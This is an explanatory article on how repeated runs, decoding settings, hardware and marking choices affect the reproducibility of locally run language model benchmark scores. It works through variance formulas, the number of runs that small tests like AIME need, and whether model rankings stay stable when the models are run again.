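# Reproducibility of Language Model Evaluations Run Locally: Repetitions, Decoding Settings and Hardware

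## What a local evaluation measures and why its score can change

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To measure how well a model does arithmetic, writes code or recalls facts, researchers give it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and report the share it answers correctly. One complete pass through the benchmark is a run. Many developers release their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download a model and test it on their own machine, which is called a local evaluation.

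A model can score differently on the same questions even when the evaluator changes nothing between runs. Neighboring models on a leaderboard may differ by only a point or two, so evaluators need to know what causes this variation and how much to expect.

### One question on its way to a score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) examines a typical local evaluation stage by stage. The evaluation tests Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, on the GSM8K test set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

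A question from GSM8K does not reach the model bare. The evaluation software wraps it in a prompt template, which adds instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and the markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's answer begins. The inference engine (the software that loads the model and generates text, such as vLLM or llama.cpp) then runs this prompt through the network and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. The vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. To turn logits into probabilities the engine divides each one by a number called the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

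probability of token i = exp(logit i / temperature) / sum of exp(logit j / temperature) over all tokens j

A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution over the next token. Two filters may then remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The engine then draws one of the remaining tokens using a random number generator, whose starting number is the seed. At temperature 0, the engine skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

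The chosen token is added to the prompt and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches the output limit. Because every token becomes input for all later ones, a single different choice can change the rest of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 50,000 possible tokens allow about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only 20 tokens, and the answers in Verma's test averaged about 290 tokens.

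When the text is complete, the software uses an extraction rule to find the final answer, compares it with the reference, and marks it 1 or 0. The score is the average of these marks.

Each of these stages can change the score substantially. Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% with an output limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, because the engine cut off every answer before it was finished. Verma also applied three extraction rules to the same set of generated answers. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, since it sometimes caught an intermediate sum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five worked examples.

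Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the model generate an answer freely. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU, three sensible combinations of prompt and scoring method gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth compared the probabilities at a position where the prompt template did not reliably put the answer letter, and gave 21.1%, close to chance. The size of this error varied widely by model, with a corresponding gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

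These effects are systematic, so an evaluator who repeats the run with the eight-token limit will again get a score near zero. But a second team that copies the benchmark and the temperature from a paper, but not the extraction rule or the order of the examples, is running a different test, even though the benchmark has the same name.

### What fixed decoding settings leave open

Papers often report that they held the decoding settings fixed, usually meaning temperature, top-k, top-p, the seed and the output limit. These settings fix how the engine turns logits into an answer, but they do not fix the logits themselves. Hydari and Iqbal's full condition for deterministic output is that the weights, the prompt, the decoding procedure, the state of the random generator and the numerical environment are all the same.

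That last item includes the engine and its version, the graphics card, the number format (BF16 and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, FP32 in 32) and the batch size, meaning how many requests the hardware processes together. Each can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers, which shifts the logits slightly. The shift usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because it always picks the top-ranked token. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises researchers not to treat temperature 0 as a guarantee of reproducibility, even with a fixed seed. Engines also apply their own defaults for any setting the evaluator leaves out.

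The model file can also vary. Evaluators with modest hardware often use quantised models, which store the weights in fewer bits, commonly about four. According to Verma, two files with the same "four-bit" label can differ in quantisation method, calibration data and the layers left at full precision, among other things. Baltes and colleagues ask every report to give the quantisation level and method, along with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

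Fixing the seed makes one sequence of random draws repeatable, but the score still depends on which sequence that seed produces. Repeating a run with the same seed tests whether the machine gives consistent results. To measure how much the score depends on the draws, the evaluator needs to repeat the run with different seeds.

### Four things "reproducible" can mean

In the strictest sense, an evaluation is reproducible if the engine produces the same tokens every time. If all the underlying numbers also match, the run is bitwise reproducible. In a looser sense, every question has to get the same mark, even if the wording of the answer changes. In a still looser sense, the evaluation only has to give the same score, though the model may have got different questions right. Many readers of a benchmark table only need the conclusion to hold, with the same model coming out ahead.

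Verma distinguishes three levels of reproducibility. The bitwise level requires exactly the same tokens, the task level compares results question by question against a tolerance set in advance, and the statistical level requires agreement within an interval over repeated runs. Someone looking for a software bug may need exact equality, but it isn't necessary for showing that one model is better at mathematics than another.

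An experiment with prefix caching shows how much the levels differ. Prefix caching stores the engine's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. Verma ran three models with the cache off and on, using greedy decoding, on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions.

| Model | Answers whose text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in score (points) |
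|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.00 |

For Qwen3-8B, nearly half the answers changed in wording, but only about 3% switched between correct and incorrect, because marking depends only on the final number and many different texts reach the same one. The switches went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the score hardly moved. A shift this small could not change which of two models scores higher if they are ten points apart, but it could if they are half a point apart. This evidence covers only one engine feature and one benchmark of short problems, so it does not show that other changes would have as little effect.

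The same output gets the same mark only if the marking is stable. Some benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of a single configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the tested model and part from the judge, which also wrote new marking criteria for each run.

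Some of an evaluation's conclusions can also hold while others fail. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight hosted models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then redrew the sample of prompts 10,000 times and ranked them again each time. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of the usable redraws, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking reliably identified the worst model but not the best, since first place depended on three prompts.

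### Run noise and question noise

Redrawing the prompts, as Sarkar did, measures a different uncertainty from rerunning the same prompts. Run noise is variation in the score that comes from the model answering the same question differently in different runs. Question noise is variation that comes from the choice of questions, since the benchmark's makers could have picked another, equally good set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise and data noise, and gives an example with only question noise. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. B is still not reliably better, because the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 such questions to another.

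Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the arithmetic for language models by treating the benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Suppose the model answers each question correctly with some fixed probability p. The question variance is the variance of p across questions. The run variance is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark. Averaging R runs divides the run variance by R and leaves the question variance alone, since a hard question is just as hard the tenth time. Averaging over N questions divides everything by N. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the result as:

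variance of the score = (question variance + run variance / R) / N

Four questions are enough to see it work. Let the model answer them correctly with probability 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

- The mean is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6.
- The run variance is (0 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.085. The questions the model always or never gets right contribute nothing.
- The question variance is the mean of the squared probabilities minus the square of the mean: 0.515 − 0.36 = 0.155.

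The question variance and the run variance add up to 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4, because marks of 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.6 have a variance of 0.24 however it is split between questions and runs. One run is therefore not enough to determine the split. With R runs, where R is at least 2, Zhou and colleagues estimate the run variance by computing q(1 − q) × R / (R − 1) for each question, where q is its observed success rate, and averaging over the questions. They then estimate the question variance by subtracting the run variance estimate, divided by R, from the variance of the observed rates.

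The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that the runs are too. Benchmarks with several questions about the same passage violate the first assumption. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independent questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run noise, unless the low temperature is what is being studied. For example, if a model answers true-or-false questions in a single token, and its probability p of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the question variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every p above one half into 1 and every p below it into 0. This removes the run variance but raises the question variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repetitions can no longer reduce any of it.

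### These questions, or questions like these

The formula above applies when the score is meant to stand for questions like the ones in the benchmark. If only these exact questions matter, their difficulty is a fact about the test and no longer a source of uncertainty, and what remains is:

variance of the score = run variance / (N × R)

The square root of either variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the value it estimates. On a reasonably large test, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of that value. For a benchmark of 400 questions with the same mix of difficulty as the four above, the standard errors in percentage points are:

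| What the score should stand for | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like these | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| These exact questions | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

Ten runs cut the uncertainty about the score on these questions by more than two thirds, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about the score on similar questions. Pooling all 4,000 answers as if they were independent gives an uncertainty of 0.77 points, which is too small for similar questions and too large for these. Zhou and colleagues found the same errors with 16 models that each answered 99 programming problems five times. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

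*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes.

The right target depends on the use. Someone checking whether a new graphics card or engine version has altered a model's results should hold the questions fixed and look only at run noise. In the 400-question example, that noise alone will typically make two single runs differ by about 2 points (1.46 times the square root of 2). Someone choosing a model for future work wants to know how it will perform on questions the benchmark does not contain. Even then, treating the benchmark's questions as a random sample is an idealisation.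 Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a programming website, and they describe these as a census of one period, not a sample from a defined population.

### What running the model locally adds

These calculations assume that the same model can be run again. Sarkar's study can no longer be repeated as designed, because its measurements ended on 11 June 2026 and the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models on 15 July. Sarkar also could not verify which weights produced the responses. If the provider had revised a model without announcing it or changing its name, the resulting changes would have looked just like run noise.

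Local weights do not change or disappear unless the evaluator replaces them. Baltes and colleagues point out that a self-hosted model can be part of a true replication package, because another team with the exact file name, a checksum and suitable hardware can start the same model with one command. Some hosted services return a fingerprint of their configuration, which helps a user notice a change but not restore the earlier configuration.

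The evaluator also chooses the engine version, can keep it for years, and controls what else runs on the machine. This allows the evaluator to send the questions one at a time or always in the same groups. On a hosted service, other users' requests can change the batches, and setting a seed does not prevent this.

Even with this control, Baltes and colleagues note, self-hosted models with identical settings sometimes produce different outputs. Verma lists what must be held constant for an exact replay, including the model file, tokenizer, driver and kernel versions, cache state, request order and the other prompts in the batch, but even holding everything on the list constant does not guarantee one. Evaluators with their own machine can at least record every item and, when two runs differ, change the items one at a time until they find the cause.

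## Thirty-question mathematics tests and the number of runs they need

A test's score varies more from run to run when the test has fewer questions. Competition mathematics is the best-studied case. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) consists of two papers of 15 problems each year, and evaluators treat a year's 30 problems as one benchmark. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points on the 2024 set (AIME'24) and by 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems from another American competition.

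In early 2025 several groups released small reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and reported large gains on these tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested the claims under uniform conditions. They first listed how the developers of about twenty models had measured AIME'24. DeepSeek had averaged 64 runs for its small models, the Open-RS team 32, the DeepScaleR team 16 and the OpenThinker team 5. The published scores of LIMO and Oat-Zero came from a single run at temperature 0. Output limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

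### How far apart two runs can be

To isolate the effect of the seed, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights 20 times each on AIME'24, AMC'23 and the 500-problem MATH500. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Distill-1.5B, on the answers of its larger model R1. Five others are versions of R1-Distill-1.5B that their developers trained further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. All runs used the same graphics card, vLLM, a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

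The paper reports that changing the seed alone moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. It calls these figures standard deviations, meaning the typical distance of a single run from the average, but they are too large for that. The run variance of a right-or-wrong mark is at most 0.25, so with 30 independent questions the standard deviation of a run is at most the square root of 0.25 / 30, or 9.1 points. The standard deviations in the paper's own results table, from ten seeds per model, fit this limit. They range from 0 to 8.9 points on AIME'24, mostly from 3 to 7, and are usually below 2 on MATH500.

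*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same noise and reports every score. The study ran DeepSeek's four distilled models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, 64 times on each of three tests. R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on AIME'24 ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, or 6 to 13 problems out of 30. Its average was 28.3% after ten runs, 32.3% after 32 and 31.2% after 64. The 64 scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which corresponds to a run variance of about 0.105 per question.

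Sun and colleagues also picked 16 seeds and ran the test 16 times with each. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the average stopped changing by the second run for every seed, because the engine was mostly producing the same answers again. The averages for different seeds still lay far apart. Sixteen runs with one seed therefore give about as much information as one run, and an evaluator who reports them as an average of 16 greatly overstates the precision.

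### What the settings added

Decoding settings changed the scores about as much as the seed did. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a model's average score changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p in the same way changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to raise both accuracy and the spread between runs, while a higher top-p raised accuracy without adding spread.

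They recommend tuning both settings for each model, so that values that suit one model don't lower another's score. They do not discuss that picking the best result inflates the score. Suppose eleven temperatures are equally good, and the evaluator averages ten runs at each, with a standard deviation of 5 points per run. The best of the eleven averages will be about 2.5 points above the true score by luck. Most of this bias cancels when comparing models that were all tuned the same way, but not when comparing a tuned model with a baseline copied from someone else's paper. Using a fresh set of runs at the chosen temperature removes the bias.

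The evaluation software made less difference. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME'24 under both lighteval and evalchemy. S1.1-7B, another reasoning model, scored 22.2% under one and 17.7% under the other. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviation is about 3 points per run, so the 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors and may be only noise between runs. The same configuration also gave scores up to 8 points apart on five computing clusters.

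Sun and colleagues measured how scores change with details that papers rarely mention. Public copies of AIME differ in whether they describe the figures that accompany some problems, and switching copies changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Placing the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, moving the correct answer to a different position had a larger effect than either, mostly over 5 points.

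To decide which of these effects were real, the study compared each one with the difference between two identical sets of 64 runs. This baseline is unreliable because it comes from a single repeat. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, both sets happened to average 31.2%, although run noise would typically separate two such averages by about 1 point. With a baseline of zero, any change looks like an effect. The 3.9-point change and the shifts on GPQA Diamond are large enough to be credible despite this problem, but many of the smaller ones are not.

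### Which gains survived

For the main re-evaluation, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with tuned settings, ten times on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23 and three times on three larger tests. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over R1-Distill-1.5B, but these almost disappeared in the new runs. The table gives seven models' gains over R1-Distill-1.5B in points, with standard errors calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

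| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Standard error | Gain on AIME'25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 2.4 | +1.7 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 2.0 | +4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 2.6 | +8.0 | 2.1 |

The authors conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. The table supports them on DeepScaleR, but they may be too harsh on two other models. Their main chart compares the new models' averages with the spread of R1-Distill-1.5B's single runs, and an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Judged by standard errors, STILL-3 gained on the 2024 problems and FastCuRL gained on both sets.

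However, the table contains fourteen comparisons, so one could easily pass two standard errors by chance. They also share a baseline, R1-Distill-1.5B, which averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 here and 31.2% in the 64 runs by Sun and colleagues, who used other settings and another graphics card. Using the higher figure would shrink every AIME'24 gain by 2.5 points and make STILL-3's doubtful again.

Models from other starting points improved more. Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction training. Oat-Zero raised its MATH500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the developers' own instruction-trained version still scored higher, at 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, here meaning training on worked solutions written by a stronger model, gave the largest gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model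 it started from. Far fewer than ten runs are enough to distinguish these gains of more than 18 points from run-to-run noise.

### Calculating the number of runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds and reporting the standard deviation along with the average. They chose ten by averaging random selections of one to ten runs and measuring how the spread of those averages fell. But the spread falls smoothly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, with no threshold at ten. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the score gap that the evaluator wants to detect.

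With R independent runs of each model on a fixed set of N questions, only run noise counts, and the variances of the two scores add. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore:

standard error = square root of ((run variance of A + run variance of B) / (N × R))

With 30 questions, R runs of each model and a run variance of 0.15 for each model, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(0.30 / 30) / √R, or 10 / √R percentage points. This is 10 points with one run of each model and 3.2 points with ten.

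A gap conventionally counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a gap of 5 points, 1.96 × 10 / √R must be at most 5, which takes 16 runs of each model. Even with 16 runs, an evaluator will miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

A true gap will be found four times in five if it is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold of 1.96, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean one time in five. The gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which takes 32 runs for a gap of 5 points. A gap of one question, or 3.3 points, needs 35 runs to reach the threshold and 71 to be found four times in five. Ten runs are enough to find a gap of about 9 points, roughly the size of DeepScaleR's gain, equally often.

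The number of runs is proportional to the run variance, so everything depends on how often the models waver:

| Run variance per question | 5-point gap: at the threshold | 5-point gap: found 4 times in 5 | One-question gap: at the threshold | One-question gap: found 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 21 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.15 | 16 | 32 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 42 | 47 | 95 |
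| 0.25 | 26 | 53 | 58 | 118 |

A run variance of 0.25 would mean that the model has an even chance on every question. Real values are lower because each test contains some problems that a model nearly always solves and others that it never solves. Sun and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek's four models imply run variances of about 0.08 to 0.13 on AIME, so 0.15 is a slightly cautious choice. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.7 points for Open-RS2, which implies a run variance of 0.18. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be a quarter too high or too low.

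The calculation assumes that every run uses a new seed, that answers within a run are independent, and that the two models' runs are independent of each other. It also assumes that both models get the same number of runs, fixed in advance, and that the evaluator makes only one comparison. Checking the gap after each run and stopping once it looks significant produces too many false differences, as does comparing ten models and reporting the largest gap. A paired comparison doesn't reduce the number of runs needed here, because pairing removes variation from the choice of questions, and the questions are fixed.

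Sun and colleagues set a different target: a single model's average should lie within 1 point of its true value with 90% confidence. This requires (1.645 × s)² runs, where s is the standard deviation of a run in points. Since s is unknown at the start, they propose estimating it from an initial batch, then adding runs until the total reaches the number required. Starting from 64 runs, they arrived at 69 to 116 for AIME and 14 to 28 for GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond needs fewer because it has 198 questions, so more of the noise averages out, even though its individual questions are no steadier than AIME problems.

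They then checked whether their earlier 64-run averages fell inside the new intervals, and three of the eight AIME averages did not. They take this as a sign that the right number of runs depends on the model and the test. Noise in the earlier averages partly explains the misses, because it should put more than a tenth of those averages outside the intervals. But one miss is too large for that explanation. R1-Distill-32B averaged 56.6% on AIME'25 in one set of runs and 53.9% in the other, nearly three standard errors apart, which suggests that something other than the seed changed between the two sets.

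### Predicting the next team's score

An evaluator may also want to know what another team will get by repeating the whole exercise. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, proposed reporting a prediction interval for this purpose. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, a new average of n runs should fall within:

average ± t × s × √(2 / n)

Here t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for many. The 2 appears because both averages are noisy.

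Blackwell and colleagues ran six models on two tests about compass directions, with 100 and 5,760 questions, and repeated most runs up to 30 times. They aimed for an interval less than 1 point wide in total. On the larger test, with default settings, all but one of the models reached that width within four runs. For temperature 0 with a fixed seed, they advise that more than three runs are rarely necessary.

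That advice does not apply to AIME. The models in that study answered in a word or two, the tests were larger, and temperature 0 removed most of the randomness from sampling. With the standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs measured for R1-Distill-1.5B, three runs give a prediction interval of ±21 points, ten give ±6 and 64 give ±2. Reaching the study's target width would take more than a thousand runs.

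The only model run locally, a small Llama 3 on a Mac, gave identical answers on every run with a fixed seed. The formula therefore gives an interval of zero width, which holds only for that machine and seed.

### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

Many papers still report one run and calculate a confidence interval from its score alone. The standard formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this approximation.

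The formula fails most visibly when scores are close to 100%. If a model solves all 15 problems of one AIME paper, p = 1 and the formula gives 100% ± 0, which would mean the model is certain to solve every problem on the next paper. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals when they applied the formula to published results on the second AIME paper of 2025. With 28 of 30 correct, the interval runs from 84% to 102%.

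The formula can also fail at less extreme scores. It estimates the interval's width from p, so a score that is too high or too low by luck often produces an interval that is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, with 80,000 tests in each round, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. The 95% interval contained it in 92.5% of the 100-question tests and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed marks, failed in a similar way.

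They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but includes every true accuracy compatible with the observed score, calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from p. It runs from 80% to 100% for 15 out of 15 and from 79% to 98% for 28 out of 30. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating that assumption with S correct answers out of N gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 15 out of 15, it runs from 79% to just under 100%.

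In the simulations, both methods came close to the intended 95% coverage at every test size. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated accuracies came from the same flat distribution that it assumes. In simulations with other distributions, it still generally did no worse than the normal formula.

Both replacements suit a single run. They treat the marks as independent, which the pooled answers of several runs are not.

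### Estimating each question separately

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply the Bayesian approach to repeated runs on a fixed set of questions. They give every question its own unknown success rate and treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. If the model answers a question correctly c times in R runs, its estimated rate is:

m = (c + 1) / (R + 2)

The estimated score is the average of m over the N questions, and its variance is:

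variance = sum of m(1 − m) over all questions / (N² × (R + 3))

The formula works for any number of runs and never gives an interval of zero width, even if every answer is correct. A longer version handles graded marks, such as partial credit, and evaluators can add earlier runs of the model as prior evidence. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between the models' scores by the square root of the sum of the scores' variances. A ratio of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the order is right. They also offer a simpler but stricter rule, which is to declare no winner while the two intervals overlap. For two equally uncertain models, this rule requires a gap about 1.4 times as large.

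When every model has the same number of runs, R, the method ranks models in the same order as their plain averages. This is because it uses the same formula for every model, multiplying the average by R / (R + 2) and adding 1 / (R + 2) to get the estimated score. The method adds a measure of uncertainty to the plain averages.

That measure needs care when there are few runs. It makes the seemingly neutral assumption that each question's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. For 30 questions together, this amounts to a firm belief that the score lies near 50%, give or take about 10 points. Suppose a model gets 9 of 30 right in its only run. The formula estimates its score at 43%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 52%, which excludes the 30% it scored. After ten runs at 30% the estimate is 33%, and after 80 it is 30.5%. The method is therefore safer for ranking models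 than for estimating a model's score, at least until there are dozens of runs.

Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models 80 times on each of four competition sets: AIME'24, AIME'25 and the 2025 problems of two university-run contests, HMMT and BrUMO. They took the ranking after 80 runs as correct, then resampled the runs and counted how many were needed for the ranking to match it and stay the same. This took 27 runs on average for BrUMO and 44 for HMMT, while on AIME'25 the ranking often failed to settle within 80 runs. Ten runs gave a nearly correct ranking on every set, and most of the later runs served to settle the order of models ranked next to each other.

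Some adjacent entries in the ranking still could not be ordered with confidence at the end. The model gpt-oss-20b has medium and high settings for how long it reasons, and after 80 runs of each on AIME'25, the confidence that one beat the other was only 52%. On BrUMO it was 97%.

In the same study, rankings by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, settled more slowly than rankings by average. That comparison favors averages, since the reference ranking also used averages and pass@k measures a different ability. The 80-run reference also contains noise, so these counts measure how many runs a ranking needs to agree with a longer experiment, which may itself rank some models incorrectly.

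A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the true success rates. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time. Reaching a ratio of 1.645 took about 199 runs, and reaching 1.96 took about 285. The formula for a fixed set of questions gives roughly 300 runs for the second threshold. A gap of 1.3 points on a test this small can be detected in principle, but few evaluators will want to do that many runs.

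### Beyond the thirty questions

No number of runs can show that a result extends beyond these 30 problems, because repetition does not reduce question noise, the uncertainty that comes from which problems are on the test. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 31.2% on AIME'24, with a run variance of 0.105 and a question variance of about 0.11. After 64 runs, the standard error of its score on these 30 problems is 0.7 points. The standard error is 6.1 points when the score is used to estimate performance on similar problems, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to 6.0. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces question noise, because the same problems tend to be hard for both, but more runs cannot remove the remaining noise.

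Hochlehnert and colleagues report that LIMR, another model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME'24, compared with 20.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. With ten runs of each model, the gain is more than six standard errors, so further runs are unlikely to reverse it. On AIME'25, however, LIMR scored 7.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7%.

The authors interpret this pattern, which they found in several models, as overfitting to the older problems. They may well be right, but the evidence is not clear-cut. The 2025 set was harder for nearly every model they tested, and differences are hard to detect when a model solves only two or three problems out of 30. A falling score also doesn't prove overfitting. DeepScaleR dropped by 6.7 points from one year to the next, but R1-Distill-1.5B dropped by 6.4, so DeepScaleR kept its lead. To distinguish overfitting from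 a harder set of problems, an evaluator would need further sets that are newer than the models.

An evaluator with only one small test set can at least report an interval that includes question noise. Bowyer and colleagues provide a model for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. Each group has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall rate. The model also fits repeated runs if each question is treated as a group and its answers as the members. The resulting interval stays wide however many runs are included, and only more problems will narrow it. Reducing R1-Distill-1.5B's standard error from 6 points to 2 would take about 270 problems of the same kind, the number in nine years of AIME.

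## Whether rankings hold when models are run again

An evaluator choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their exact scores. Running all the models again tests whether the ranking holds.

### Eight models, three runs each

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on AI4Math, a set of 105 university-level mathematics problems. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Opus 4, Grok-4 and the downloadable Llama 3.3 70B. They answered the problems in Spanish and in English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Every model ran three times in each of these four conditions, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The researchers marked all of the roughly 10,000 answers by hand.

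GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%. If a change means a switch between right and wrong, these rates can be converted into run variance. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets the same mark in all three runs with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so its mark changes with probability 3p(1 − p). This is three times the run variance, p(1 − p). Rates of 35% and 10% therefore correspond to run variances of 0.117 and 0.033, and a score on 105 problems would have a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points for the GPT-4o models and 1.8 for Grok-4.

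Answer-change rates can be compared only between studies with the same number of runs. If a model solves a problem nine times in ten, its results will differ between runs in 27% of three-run experiments and 41% of five-run experiments.

The study also reports intraclass correlations, the share of variation in marks due to consistent differences between problems. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 and averaged 0.68. GPT-4o mini never exceeded 0.52, while Grok-4 and o3-mini reached at least 0.77 in most conditions. A model with a high value tends to solve the same problems in every run, but its rank can still change. Two models with the same average score could both have a correlation of 0.86, and their order in any run would still depend on chance.

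Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared the ranking from each run with the ranking from all three runs combined. 10 of the 12 single-run rankings reversed at least one pair of models. The researchers report that a second run removes about 83% of these reversals, and they recommend two runs by default and a third for high-precision work.

### Testing the two-run advice

Ten unstable rankings out of twelve is less serious than it sounds, because a ranking of eight models counts as unstable if any one of its 28 pairs is reversed, even if the two models are almost tied. A complete reshuffle counts the same as a single reversal. Longer leaderboards are also more likely to count as unstable, because they have more pairs that could be reversed.

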